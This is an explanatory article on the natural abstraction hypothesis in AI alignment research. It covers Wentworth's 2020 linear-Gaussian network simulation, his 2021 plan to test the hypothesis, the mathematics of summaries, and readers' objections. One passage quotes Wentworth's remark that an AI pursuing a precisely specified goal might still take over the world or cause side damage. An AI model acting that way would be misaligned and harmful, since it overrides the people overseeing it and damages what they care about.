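# Early numerical experiments of the natural abstraction research program, 2020 to 2022

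## What it means to compute an abstraction

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. It also holds that these summaries are the objects and categories people already think in, and that many kinds of mind will learn approximately the same ones.

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want), proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis and tried to test it on simulated systems between 2020 and 2022. He planned to simulate a system in full, compute which summaries it supports, and then check whether a learner, meaning anything trained on data from that system, had found the same summaries.

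Alignment researchers cared about abstractions because people value things like trees, cars and other people, while physics describes particles, whose positions almost nobody cares about. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the 2021 post that announced the project, Wentworth argued that this makes it hard to define "what we want" in physical terms, and hard to translate between human concepts and those inside a machine-learning system. If the machine already has roughly the human concept of a tree, much of the translation problem goes away. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that anyone trying to learn human values could then look only at preferences over large-scale things, instead of considering every possible preference over quantum fields. Shared concepts would make goals easier to state, but getting a system to pursue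 those goals is a further problem.

One of Wentworth's arguments in the interview for expecting agreement is that children learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that, by Wentworth's rough count, learning the right one by brute force would take something like two to the power of a million samples. Children must therefore start with a strong prior sense of which groupings are worth naming. That seems right, but it supports the hypothesis only weakly, because human children also share a brain design, and a common inborn bias would explain how quickly they learn even if nothing in the structure of the world favored those groupings.

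Wentworth published the work as posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, rather than as journal papers, and described most of the 2020 posts as a log of work in progress. Most of the objections are in comment threads. Funding came largely through one grantmaker. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) paid $30,000 for a theory of abstraction suited to "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The fund's *May 2021* grant report (2021) lists another $35,000 for tools to test the hypothesis. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the assessment, thought the question highly relevant to AI safety strategy but did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his own view of it much. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a more conventional paper, came years after the experiments.

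### Information at a distance

A one-gram steel gear turning in a gearbox contains about 10²² atoms. Each atom's velocity takes three numbers to write down, so the velocities of *n* atoms take 3*n* numbers. In *Anatomy of a Gear*, Wentworth asks how much of this information matters anywhere else. The vibrations of neighboring atoms are correlated, but the correlation dies away over a short distance. The motions of the atoms in one small chunk of the gear therefore give almost no information about the atoms on the far side, except through their average. That average gives a decent estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning and, because the teeth mesh, some information about how fast the other gears are turning. One number is therefore enough to summarize what matters about the gear to the rest of the gearbox. *Anatomy of a Gear* uses the rotation speed and the 2021 announcement uses the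 rotation angle, but the difference does not matter here.

Wentworth lists some limits of the one-number summary. It doesn't help predict the sound the gear makes when struck, because the sound depends on how all the small parts vibrate. The motion of cloth has no short description, because cloth folds in too many ways. At the end of the post, Wentworth asks readers how temperature fits in. A hot gear warms its neighbors, so temperature looks like a second number that matters outside the gear, at least for questions about heat.

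To turn the example into a definition, call the detailed variables of the gear X, and call some group of variables far from it Y. Between them lie other variables, Z, through which any influence of X on Y has to pass. Noise in Z wipes out most of the detail in X. A summary is a function f(X) that keeps whatever survives:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far from X.

The left side is the probability of each possible state of Y given all of X, and the right side is the probability given only the summary f(X). When the two are equal, the rest of X adds no information about Y. Setting f(X) = X always satisfies the equation, so the hypothesis is substantive only because it also claims that f(X) can be far smaller than X.

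Wentworth's post *What is Abstraction?* describes an abstract model as one that discards information from a detailed model while still answering some set of questions correctly. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes and still gives the shortest route to Central Park. But Wentworth saw that this definition allows a kind of cheating, because anything counts as a map of anything if one can look at the map first and then choose questions it happens to answer. The later *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, from 2020, prevents this by fixing the questions in advance as all questions about things far away. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat another star as a point, because only its total mass and center of mass make a difference at that range. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because they affect things more than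 a few microns away only through the numbers they encode.

In the 2020 post, Wentworth also chooses to average over the variables close to X, since the summary only has to answer questions about variables far away. Whether one voltage matters may depend on the voltages next to it, and a summary that covered every possible case would have to keep far more information. The post then gives a second, causal version of the definition for planning, in which the summary must also predict what happens when someone deliberately changes X or changes things far away. For example, a driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the two city routes separately if only the choice of highway and the rough arrival time link them. The simulations used the first, predictive version.

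Readers raised several objections. One, commenting on *What is Abstraction?*, invented a property of DNA strings that depends on whether a scrambled code computed from the string is a prime number. An agent that cared about that property would find it a useful concept, so usefulness seems to depend on goals. Wentworth granted that this was technically true, but replied that some compressed information serves a far wider range of goals than other information does. The reply is reasonable, but it makes "natural" a matter of degree. Another reader asked whether a summary still counts if it is encrypted so that no feasible computation could recover the contents. Wentworth answered that the definitions assume unlimited computing power. This leaves a gap in a theory about what learners will find, since every actual learner has limited computing power. A third commenter, on the 2020 post, brought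 up row hammer, an attack in which rapid access to one row of computer memory flips bits in neighboring rows. The low-level charges leak through the abstraction, and the definition does not cover partial leaks because it requires exact equality.

### Distance in a network of variables

Computing an abstraction requires a definition of "far away" that a program can use, and Wentworth took his from Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of random variables joined by arrows, with no loops, in which each variable depends directly only on its parents, the variables whose arrows point into it. The simplest kind to calculate with is the linear-Gaussian network, where each variable equals a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise. The distance between two variables is the number of steps between them along the arrows, in either direction, and a neighborhood is the group of variables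 within a set number of steps of a chosen center.

Noise can remove detail along a chain of variables. Suppose each variable in a linear-Gaussian chain has a correlation of 0.5 with the next. Correlations multiply along the chain, so after ten steps the correlation between the two ends is about 0.001. If the correlation at each link were 0.999, the ends would still have a correlation of 0.99. Information about one atom's vibration fades quickly, as in the first chain, while information about the gear's rotation persists, as in the second.

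A Markov blanket in such a network is a set of variables that forms a boundary. Once those variables are known, everything inside the boundary is independent of everything outside. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described distance in terms of nested blankets, like spheres around a point, so that information from the middle must pass through every layer to reach the outside. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that one can pack the spheres tightly or loosely, and Wentworth agreed that the construction gives no units of distance. It defines only what it means to go farther and farther out. Filan also asked about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth answered that one can draw the blankets along either beam and will get a different summary for each. The summary of a system therefore depends on which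 direction counts as "far", unless one asks for a summary that serves all directions together.

### Counting the numbers two groups share

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Discarding part of X to get f(X) can never increase the mutual information with Y, and leaves it unchanged exactly when P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)). Mutual information is very hard to calculate for most systems, because it involves a sum or integral over every possible state, but normal variables are a major exception.

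A normal variable follows the bell curve. A group of variables is jointly normal when every weighted sum of them is normal, as is the case for the variables in a linear-Gaussian network. The means and covariances of such a group determine its joint distribution. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, but other variables with zero covariance may be dependent. For example, a variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability has zero covariance with its own square, although it determines the square.

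Now take two atoms from one part of the gear, X₁ and X₂, and two from a distant part, Y₁ and Y₂. Let T stand for the rotation of the gear, with variance 1, and let each atom's motion be a multiple of T plus its own independent noise, also with variance 1:

- X₁ = T + noise, X₂ = 2T + noise
- Y₁ = 3T + noise, Y₂ = T + noise

The noise terms have nothing to do with one another, so every covariance between the two parts comes from T and is just the product of the two multipliers. Put into a matrix C, the covariances are:

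| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁** | 3 | 1 |
| **X₂** | 6 | 2 |

The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank one (the rank is the number of linearly independent rows). The textbook formula for predicting one set of normal variables from another gives a best estimate of ½(X₁ + 2X₂) for Y₁ and ⅙(X₁ + 2X₂) for Y₂. Both estimates depend on X only through X₁ + 2X₂, and the remaining uncertainty about Y is the same whatever value X takes, so f(X) = X₁ + 2X₂ satisfies the condition exactly. With a thousand atoms on each side, the matrix would have a million entries but still have rank one, and one number would still be enough.

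If the bottom-right entry were 4 instead of 2, neither row would be a multiple of the other. The rank would then be two, and the two parts of the gear would share two separate numbers.

Nobody can spot such patterns by eye in a large matrix, but the singular value decomposition (SVD) reveals them. It splits a matrix into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. The matrix in the table has one, about 7.07, and the version with a 4 has two, about 7.84 and 0.77. The basic method in *Computing Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth's 2021 post on a much larger network, is to compute the covariance matrix between two far-apart neighborhoods, take its SVD and count the nonzero singular values. Each nonzero singular value has a left singular vector, a list of weights on the X variables, which the post uses as the formula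 for one number in the summary.

The count is right for normal variables, but the singular vectors don't always give the right weights. In the gear example, the left singular vector has weights in the ratio 1 to 2, which matches X₁ + 2X₂. If the second atom were noisier, with a noise variance of 4, the matrix C and its SVD would stay the same, but the best predictions would depend on 2X₁ + X₂, because a noisier measurement should get less weight. In general, multiplying the singular vector by the inverse of X's own covariance matrix gives the correct weights.

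Calculated singular values are also seldom exactly zero, so someone has to decide which ones are small enough to ignore. Slides for a talk by Wentworth, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (also the title of the 2020 post), list singular values that begin 598,000, 121 and 0.19. Covariance depends on the scale of the variables, so the first value being nearly 5,000 times the second does not establish that the system has one dominant shared number. Two quantities that each vary by about 0.01, with a correlation of 0.99, have a covariance of about 0.0001 and share 2.8 bits of information, while two that each vary by about 100, with a correlation of 0.1, have a covariance of 1,000 and share less than a hundredth of a bit. Rescaling each group first, so that its own variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1, solves both this problem and the one with the weights, because every singular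 value is then a correlation between 0 and 1.

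## The 2020 simulation of a large system of normal variables

Wentworth ran the program's first numerical experiment in April 2020, a year before he announced a plan to test the hypothesis. He called it a "quick test", and it takes up the last part of a post that is mostly informal mathematics. His idea was that noise destroys information held only in the relationships between variables, so the information that survives at a distance should have a simple form.

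### Information that no single variable holds

The standard example is the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, X₁ and X₂, where Y is 1 if the coins land differently and 0 if they match. Seeing one coin leaves the odds for Y at fifty-fifty, but seeing both determines Y, so the pair holds one bit of information about Y although neither coin holds any alone. Similarly, if Y records whether the number of heads among a hundred fair coins is odd, any 99 of the coins give no information about Y.

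*Noise Simplifies*, which Wentworth posted five days before the test, uses the example of whether the sum of a long list of random whole numbers from 1 to 10 is odd or even. Someone who knows every number can find the answer with some arithmetic, but if one number is missing, the others are useless and the best available model is a coin flip. Wentworth concluded that ignorance can make a large system simpler to model. One commenter objected to this wording because the coin-flip model was available all along and the missing number only makes it the best one. That seems right, but the argument needs only this weaker claim.

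Another commenter thought the example was too convenient because the numbers from 1 to 10 are half odd and half even, so one missing number completely hides whether the total is odd or even. If the list draws on 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 1 instead, a missing number is even with odds of 5 to 1, and the sum of the known numbers is still a good guide to whether the total is odd or even. Someone replied that this advantage fades quickly as more numbers go missing. With five missing, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, and with ten they are about 1.04 to 1. So the argument needs many unknown inputs, which is a safe assumption for the atoms in a gear.

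Other information survives noise easily. If one earthquake sensor in a region fails, the rest can still detect an earthquake, because each sensor's readings are informative by themselves and overlap with the others'.

### What Naive Bayes throws away

To make the idea precise, Wentworth needed to measure how much of the information about Y in X₁, …, Xₙ lies only in the relationships among those variables. Adding up the information in each variable separately doesn't work, because it counts overlapping information several times.

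His solution was to imagine running the whole system many times and keeping only the runs that end with the same Y. Take X₁ from one of these runs, X₂ from another, and so on. Each variable keeps its own connection to Y, but the variables lose any further connection to one another. Predicting Y as if the data came from this scrambled system gives the Naive Bayes approximation, which treats every variable as a separate piece of evidence:

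P̃(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X₁ | Y) · … · P(Xₙ | Y) / Z(X)

Z(X) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wentworth defined distributed information as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true P(Y | X) and this approximation, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode Y using the approximation instead of the true distribution. In the two-coin example, Naive Bayes gives each value of Y a probability of 1/2 even though X determines Y, so the distributed information is one bit, which is all the information X gives about Y.

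Neuroscientists already had the formula Wentworth used to separate distributed information from redundancy, though he wrote that he had not found such a measure in the literature. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, credit it to Nirenberg and Latham, who called it ΔI and used it to study how much the correlations between neurons matter for working out what an animal has seen or heard. *MINT*, a 2025 software toolbox for neuroscience, still removes correlations with the same kind of scrambling, by shuffling recordings made in response to the same stimulus.

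The earlier work also shows that the formula doesn't isolate distributed information. In one of Timme and colleagues' examples, X₁ and X₂ are always equal, so the relationship between them can't carry any additional information about Y. Yet ΔI is 0.0337 bits, more than the 0.0323 bits that the two variables carry about Y in total. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident, and the formula counts the resulting error as distributed information. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) points to another case where ΔI exceeds the total, and concludes that ΔI measures something different from information held jointly. Wentworth defined the non-distributed information as the total minus the distributed part, so in these cases the non-distributed information is negative.

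This matters for the theory because a good summary is made of overlapping evidence. Suppose 100 atoms each give a reading of the gear's rotation T plus independent noise, where T and each noise term have variance 1. Let Y be one more reading of the same kind. Together, the 100 readings carry about 0.49 bits of information about Y, but the formula puts their distributed information at about 21 bits.

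The same example is a counterexample to a step in Wentworth's argument, that distributed information can only fall or stay the same when some variables go from known to unknown. If T is known, all the readings are independent, so Naive Bayes is exact and the distributed information is zero. Hiding T raises it to 21 bits. The argument relied on an inequality from *Integrating Hidden Variables Improves Approximation*, a short post from a few days earlier, which shows that averaging over a hidden variable never makes an approximation worse. That inequality is correct, but it applies to the average of the old approximations, and a new Naive Bayes model built after T is hidden is a different approximation.

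The coin and parity examples still support the intuition that noise destroys information held only in relationships, but the proof does not. Even if the inequality is accepted, it doesn't give a rate of loss. Wentworth noted that he had not shown how much distributed information disappears, and then asked what a system would look like if all of it did.

### Local or everywhere

Suppose, then, that distributed information is zero for every choice of Y and every set of variables used to predict it. Wentworth showed that, if no two variables are independent, one can write the joint distribution with any variable at the center. For three variables, two of the ways are:

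P(X₁, X₂, X₃) = P(X₁) · P(X₂ | X₁) · P(X₃ | X₁)

P(X₁, X₂, X₃) = P(X₂) · P(X₁ | X₂) · P(X₃ | X₂)

In each line the first two factors multiply to P(X₁, X₂), so they cancel, leaving P(X₃ | X₁) = P(X₃ | X₂). X₁ and X₂ therefore give the same information about X₃. It follows that any two variables are independent given any third. Each piece of information is then either local, belonging to one variable and unrelated to the rest, or global, contained in every variable. Wentworth said that he had not ruled out other solutions and had yet to work out the case where some pairs are independent and others are not. He guessed that in that case each piece of information would be present throughout some group of variables and absent outside it.

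A variable with several components can hold both kinds, as an atom has its own vibration and also a share in the gear's rotation. A single normal variable has no room for that. If two normal variables are independent given a third, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the third:

r₁₂ = r₁₃ · r₂₃ and r₁₃ = r₁₂ · r₂₃, so r₁₂ = r₁₂ · r₂₃²

Either r₁₂ is zero, or r₂₃ is 1 or −1. So the theory predicts that every pair in a system of normal variables will be either uncorrelated or perfectly correlated.

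### The simulation

Wentworth built a linear-Gaussian network in which each variable could depend on any of the earlier ones:

Xᵢ = Zᵢ + the sum of θᵢⱼ · Xⱼ over all j < i

Zᵢ is normal noise with variance 1. Each weight θᵢⱼ is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise a random number between 0 and s. The connection density p sets how many parents a variable has, and the connection strength s sets how strongly those parents affect it. Wentworth treated a random subset of the variables as observed and looked at the correlations among them.

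The first run Wentworth reported had 1,000 variables, 100 of them observed, with p = 0.05 and s = 0.3. The picture of the correlation matrix showed strong horizontal and vertical lines, as a rank-one matrix does. It also showed a visible diagonal, which he read as the part of each variable that was independent of the rest. He measured the pattern with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. By that measure, the rank-one part accounted for about 98.9% of the correlation.

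The 98.9% figure is good evidence that one shared signal dominated the system, but the theory predicts perfect copies of that signal, and fairly noisy copies would give a similar figure. If all 100 variables had a correlation of only 0.5 with one another, the best rank-one approximation would still account for about 99% of the sum of squares, because the matrix has 9,900 entries off the diagonal and only 100 on it.

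The second run had 2,000 variables, 200 of them observed, and kept p at 0.05 while s increased. At low strength, the variables were almost independent. As s rose, most of them rapidly became almost perfectly correlated. Wentworth compared this to a phase transition, such as a crystal melting or iron becoming magnetized. His measure picked up only the largest group of correlated variables, but he judged from looking at the output that this group was heavily dominant.

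### How much of the jump is growth

A simpler system produces a similar change for a reason that has little to do with noise destroying information. As an illustration, which is not from Wentworth's post, take a chain in which each variable is *w* times the one before it plus fresh noise:

Xₖ = w · Xₖ₋₁ + noise

The starting variable X₀ and every noise term have variance 1. The table gives the correlation between X₀ and X₁₀, first for this chain and then for a version in which each variable is rescaled to variance 1 before the next is computed from it.

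| Weight *w* | Ordinary chain | Rescaled chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00085 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

In the ordinary chain with a weight of 2, each step doubles the signal and adds noise of constant size, so the early noise terms reduce the correlation most and the later ones hardly matter. A chain of a thousand steps would still have a correlation of 0.87 between its ends. In the rescaled chain, the correlation keeps shrinking toward zero, whatever the weight.

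Researchers who study causal discovery, the problem of working out from data which variables influence which, later ran into the same effect. They often test their algorithms on random networks much like Wentworth's. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order in Additive Noise Models*, analyzed chains with randomly drawn weights. If the average logarithm of the weights' sizes is above zero, the variance grows without limit, and the other variables explain nearly all of the variance of variables far down the chain. If the average is below zero, the product of the weights shrinks toward zero, and dependence along long paths becomes hard to detect. These match Wentworth's two regimes, and in a chain the weights alone decide between them. (For his much larger network in 2021, Wentworth chose weights near the critical point between the two.)

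His 2020 network was not a chain, but one can estimate the growth in it. All the weights are positive, so influences arriving by different routes add up instead of canceling. Counting the zeros, the average weight from one variable to a later one is a = ps/2. Adding up every route, the noise in variable *k* reaches a later variable *i* with an average total weight of a(1 + a)^(i−k−1). Squaring these totals and adding them gives a minimum for the average variance that a variable inherits from earlier noise. Its own noise contributes 1. For a network of 2,000 variables with p = 0.05, the minimum is:

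| Strength *s* | 1,000th variable | 2,000th variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 53 | 1,100,000 |

As s rises from 0.05 to 0.2, inherited noise goes from a small part to almost all of a variable's variance, even in the middle of the network. In the first run, with 1,000 variables and s = 0.3, the last variable inherits a variance of at least 11,000 on average. Exponential growth alone would therefore produce a sudden jump.

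The comparison with melting is also doubtful, because a network half as large needs roughly twice the connection strength for similar growth, whereas a small block of ice melts at the same temperature as a large one.

But growth probably explains only part of the jump. A variable near the end of the first run has about 50 parents, with an average weight of 0.15. Even without growth, if each parent had variance 1 and they already moved together, they would contribute a variance of about 56, against 1 from the variable's own noise. This is averaging, as in the gear. Repeating the test with rescaled variables would show how much of the jump averaging explains.

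Whether growth counts as an artifact depends on the system. The gear's rotation, for example, carries through the gearbox without growing. In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) treat growth as an artifact and propose rescaling each variable as the simulation generates it. They prove that the share of a variable's variance explained by its parents then stays below a fixed limit, however large the network, as long as the number of parents and the size of the weights are bounded. They also suggest that rescaling may be physically reasonable, because a mechanism can't put out more energy than it takes in. However, Reisach and colleagues scored how consistently the explainable share of variance rises from causes to effects in a real dataset of 11 variables involved in protein signaling, and found a score of 0.82, where 0.5 means no pattern and 1 a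 perfect one. That is a single small dataset, and they regard the question of how common the pattern is in real data as open.

### What the network left out

Wentworth admitted that the simulation did not follow his assumptions carefully, and said he wanted to see how sensitive the result was to the exact conditions. One large departure is that his theory was about variables separated by many layers of hidden ones, but the network had no spatial structure and so many connections that almost no variables were far apart. With 1,000 variables and p = 0.05, about 92% of pairs are within two steps of each other. With 2,000 variables, more than 99% are.

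Normal variables were also an odd choice for testing whether noise destroys information held only in the relationships between variables, because they can't reproduce the exclusive-or. If each variable in a jointly normal system is uncorrelated with Y, the whole group is independent of Y. Normal variables can hold weaker kinds of joint information, as when one variable reveals the noise in another. But Wentworth reported only correlations and did not track distributed information as the number of hidden variables grew. The simulation therefore tested whether a system could produce the result he predicted, but not whether it did so for the reason he gave.

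Because each variable was a single number, the test also couldn't show local and global information together in one variable, as in the gear's atoms. It had no learner, so it could provide evidence only about whether a system allows a compact summary, not about whether different minds would find the same one.

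## The 2021 proposal for testing the hypothesis in simulations

On April 6, 2021, Wentworth announced a larger project in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He considered the hypothesis mainly a claim about the real world that experiments would have to settle. But he thought nobody yet had the tools to run them, so most of his plan was to build those tools.

### Three claims, three experiments

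Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims and matched a type of experiment to each.

| Claim | What it means | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | Most physical systems have a small summary of what matters far away | Simulate something realistic in fair detail and see whether information at a distance is low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers can express it |
| Human-compatibility | The summaries match everyday human concepts | Run the same kind of simulation and see whether people recognize the summaries |
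| Convergence | Many kinds of mind learn them | Train a predictor or agent in an environment with known abstractions and look for them inside it |

The tests of abstractability and human-compatibility both start by computing the same summary of a system. Wentworth used the example of a box of balls that bounce without losing energy to explain why detail disappears. Chaos magnifies any small uncertainty about the balls' positions and speeds until only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box are useful for predicting the distant future. The abstractability test would measure whether the summary contains about three numbers or thousands, and the human-compatibility test would check whether those numbers match concepts people have. A physicist would recognize these three from the ideal gas law, but another system might have a short summary that matches no human concept,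 and so pass the abstractability test but fail the human-compatibility test. Testing human-compatibility also requires a system people have concepts about, which rules out random networks like the one from 2020.

Wentworth treated convergence as a more mathematical claim, which someone would ideally prove, using experiments to find which theorems to aim for. One reader asked whether it would be enough for different learners to make the same predictions and recommend the same actions. Wentworth said no, because systems with very different internal structures can behave identically, and the hypothesis is about the structures. This makes the test much harder, because someone has to look inside the learner and know what to look for.

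### A more specific experiment

The announcement describes the experiments only in general terms, but Wentworth sketched one in more detail for a reader who had offered to help with modeling. It begins with a finite-element model, which represents solid objects as many small connected pieces. Each piece's starting position and momentum has a little independent normal noise. The next step is to compute the Jacobian J, a matrix whose entries give how much each final variable changes when one starting variable changes slightly. If the uncertainty stays small throughout the run, the final state is also approximately normal, and standard algebra gives its covariance matrix as

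Cov(final state) = σ² · J · Jᵀ

where σ² is the variance of the starting noise and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. "Far away" here means later in time. The SVD of J ranks the directions in the starting state by how strongly they affect the final one, so if only a few singular values are large, only a few numbers about the start matter later. Wentworth predicted that the nonzero entries of each singular vector would roughly belong to the pieces of one object. A program could then find the objects in a simulation without anyone telling it what an object is.

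For example, a two-dimensional simulation might contain two separate disks, each made of 50 particles joined by springs with internal friction, and both starting at rest. Each particle has two position coordinates and two momentum components, so the full state is 400 numbers. Once the vibrations die out, each disk can be described by six numbers: its position, its orientation and the corresponding momenta. About 12 of the 400 singular values should therefore stay large. The singular vectors are less reliable than this count, because identical disks have singular values in equal pairs and the SVD may return vectors that mix the two disks. Making the disks slightly different removes this ambiguity by making the paired values unequal.

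Wentworth required that the system not be chaotic and that it contain more than rigid objects, because the method would obviously work for those. A reader later tried the idea on a simple particle simulation, and eventually ran hundreds of particles for more than 1,000 steps. But the computed values exploded even for an arrangement that looked stable, so the attempt never tested the prediction about objects. Wentworth suspected that the individual particles were moving chaotically even though the arrangement as a whole moved steadily.

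He also suggested adding sensors and actuators to the simulated world and training a controller to operate them. As a small test of convergence, one could then have checked whether the controller's internal data structures matched the singular vectors, and repeated the check with other sensors, network designs and training methods.

### The order of work

The first step in Wentworth's plan was a program that would take a low-level simulation as input and return the system's abstractions. At first, it only had to work approximately, on a reasonable range of realistic systems. He lacked a practical algorithm, and he already knew that brute-force calculation would be hopeless for large systems. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update*, from September 2021, he recalled starting with a working proof of concept for linear systems, which he hoped to extend to somewhat more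 complex ones through linear approximations.

The next step in the proposal was a program to check whether a learner has a particular abstraction. It would take the trained learner and the summaries from the earlier program, and report whether the learner's internals contain those summaries. Wentworth had no efficient method for this. An obvious approach is to train a simple model to predict the summary from the learner's internal activity, but this can succeed even if the learner hasn't computed the summary. For example, if a network merely copies its raw inputs into its first layer, the simple model can compute the gear's summary, X₁ + 2X₂, from the copies. A useful check has to show that the learner keeps this sum and discards the other information in its inputs, or at least that its predictions depend on the sum.

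With both programs in hand, Wentworth wanted to train many kinds of learner in many environments and record which abstractions each one learned. The records would suggest a model, the model would suggest new tests, and some of the patterns would become theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions where. Further experiments would look at cases the theorems did not cover. (One reader added that they should sometimes look at the covered cases too, in case a theorem's assumptions fail in practice.)

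Wentworth wrote that he was not sure what the theorems should say. One lead he mentioned was modular variation of goals, the idea that a system facing changing goals built from the same subproblems tends to develop a separate part for each subproblem. He was also unsure which minds the theorems should cover. He told a commenter that he did not expect all intelligent systems to converge, and that the right class had something to do with limited computation and with evolution, defined broadly enough to include neural network training.

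The last stage was a general measuring tool, which he called an "abstraction thermometer". It would find every learnable abstraction in the environment where it was placed and write them in one standard format. It would come with a proof that it works for a fairly general class of environments. The final test of the hypothesis would be to point the thermometer at the real world and see whether people recognize the abstractions it finds. This requires much more than the first program, which starts from a simulation with every variable and rule available. The thermometer would have to learn from observations, and its proof would apply to the real world only if the real world belongs to the class of environments it covers.

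One reader worried that such a tool might speed up AI development, and another that a practical version would be close to superintelligence, since much of science consists of finding the right abstractions. Wentworth replied to the first that the most interesting new ability would be to specify human concepts precisely. An AI given the goal of putting a strawberry on a plate would then actually put a strawberry on a plate, though it might still take over the world and knock over some vases in the process. He did not expect a sudden jump in machine-learning performance, but he conceded that the research might make AI systems more profitable without making them safe. His forecast of no sudden jump seems right for the early stages of the plan, but it is harder to believe for a finished tool, which would automate a good part of science.

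### Money and time

The Long-Term Future Fund says it paid its $35,000 grant on April 2, four days before the announcement. Four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not score it. Hubinger wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even if he had not found the project exciting, because researchers with a good record should have "a sort of tenure". He also mentioned that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who work on the theory of agents, thought well of Wentworth. The scores are therefore at least as much evidence of Wentworth's standing in a small field as of the plan's chances of success.

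Wentworth promised to spend at least six months on the project. He spent all six months on the first stage of the plan, then wrote in the update that he felt very close to the "first big milestone", the program that turns a simulation into a list of abstractions.

### Must there be one right set of concepts?

A commenter distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Implications and Evidence*, a post from December 2021, identifies the commenter as John Maxwell. In the "useful" version, there are many workable abstractions, but few enough that an AI searching widely would probably find the human ones. In the "unique" version, everyone converges on the same abstractions. Maxwell accepted only the useful version, because languages, cultures and rival schools within a science divide up the world differently even though human brains are nearly identical. Some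 ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and an advanced AI might likewise have concepts that people today lack.

Wentworth's replies to other readers suggest a position in between. He agreed that minds use different abstractions, since people on an equatorial island may never need a concept of snow. But he thought they all choose from the same set. In a comment on the December post, he predicted that islanders taken somewhere snowy would immediately see snow as a distinct thing.

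This has a mathematical difficulty even in the simplest case. Suppose two distant parts of a machine share two numbers, A and B. The pair A + B and A − B carries exactly the same information, so one learner could store A and B while another stores A + B and A − B. They would have the same summary but divide it into different concepts. The definition of a summary determines only what information a learner needs, so something else has to determine how that information is divided.

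### Where does the summary end?

Maxwell also doubted that summaries have a definite size. Someone who knows the ideal gas law can predict a box of gas a little better by also measuring the air currents in it. Maxwell therefore thought the right question was how much information about distant parts of a system each additional number provides. A graph of this might bend at the point where further numbers add little, but it need not. Another commenter recalled an example from botany, in which about eight traits of plant species, such as height and seed size, reduce to two dimensions that account for about 80% of the variation. This commenter saw no clear reason to stop at two dimensions, or to go past one.

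A made-up example shows how the cutoff affects the abstractability test. Suppose two groups of normal variables share a series of independent numbers whose correlations across the groups start at 0.9 and halve each time, to 0.45, 0.225 and so on. The first number carries about 85% of the shared information, the first two carry 96% and the first three 99%. The summary is small in each case, but the cutoff determines whether it contains one, two or three numbers. If the correlations fell more slowly, the cutoff could determine whether the system passes the test.

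A related objection was that a mind too small to hold the full summary must keep only part of it, and its values will decide which part. Wentworth replied that people can refer to a summary without computing it. Nobody can hold the whole statistical pattern in the DNA of trees in mind, but people can still talk about it, study it and use it in an argument. This explains how people can share a large concept, but it does not give a rule for where a summary ends.

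### Values, tasks and neighboring concepts

Several readers thought concepts depend on what people are trying to do. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes did not exist. The navigators had just as much trouble with Western maps. The reader also mentioned American property law, which once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height and had to change when airplanes arrived.

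Wentworth answered that values affect which abstractions a mind picks but not which ones are available. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of trees, just like an alien that had never seen the Earth. He read the property case as a faulty legal definition of an unchanged concept. That is possible, but a defender of the hypothesis could say the same about almost any concept that appears to change, so the reply needs an independent way to tell a bad definition from a new concept.

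Another commenter found the hypothesis more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts and their long evolutionary history. Wentworth later partly conceded this point. In a comment on the December post, he gave at least an 85% chance that the hypothesis is true and the things people care about are natural abstractions, up from about 70% earlier. He was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

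His replies rely on the claim that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A mind may have or lack the concept of a tree, but no other natural concept is arbitrarily close to it. If the claim is true, a rough indication is enough to pick out exactly one concept, which would explain how people learn words from so few examples. It would also let researchers specify human concepts without a detailed model of human values.

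One reader objected that concepts should shift slightly, just as the best 100 colors for compressing a picture of a dog shift slightly with the measure of error, the algorithm, the dog and the camera angle. Wentworth accepted the slight shifts but denied that they add up to a continuum. Given data in six clumps, one algorithm may find all six, another may group them into two or three, and a poor one may find only a single mass, but no series of intermediate answers connects these results.

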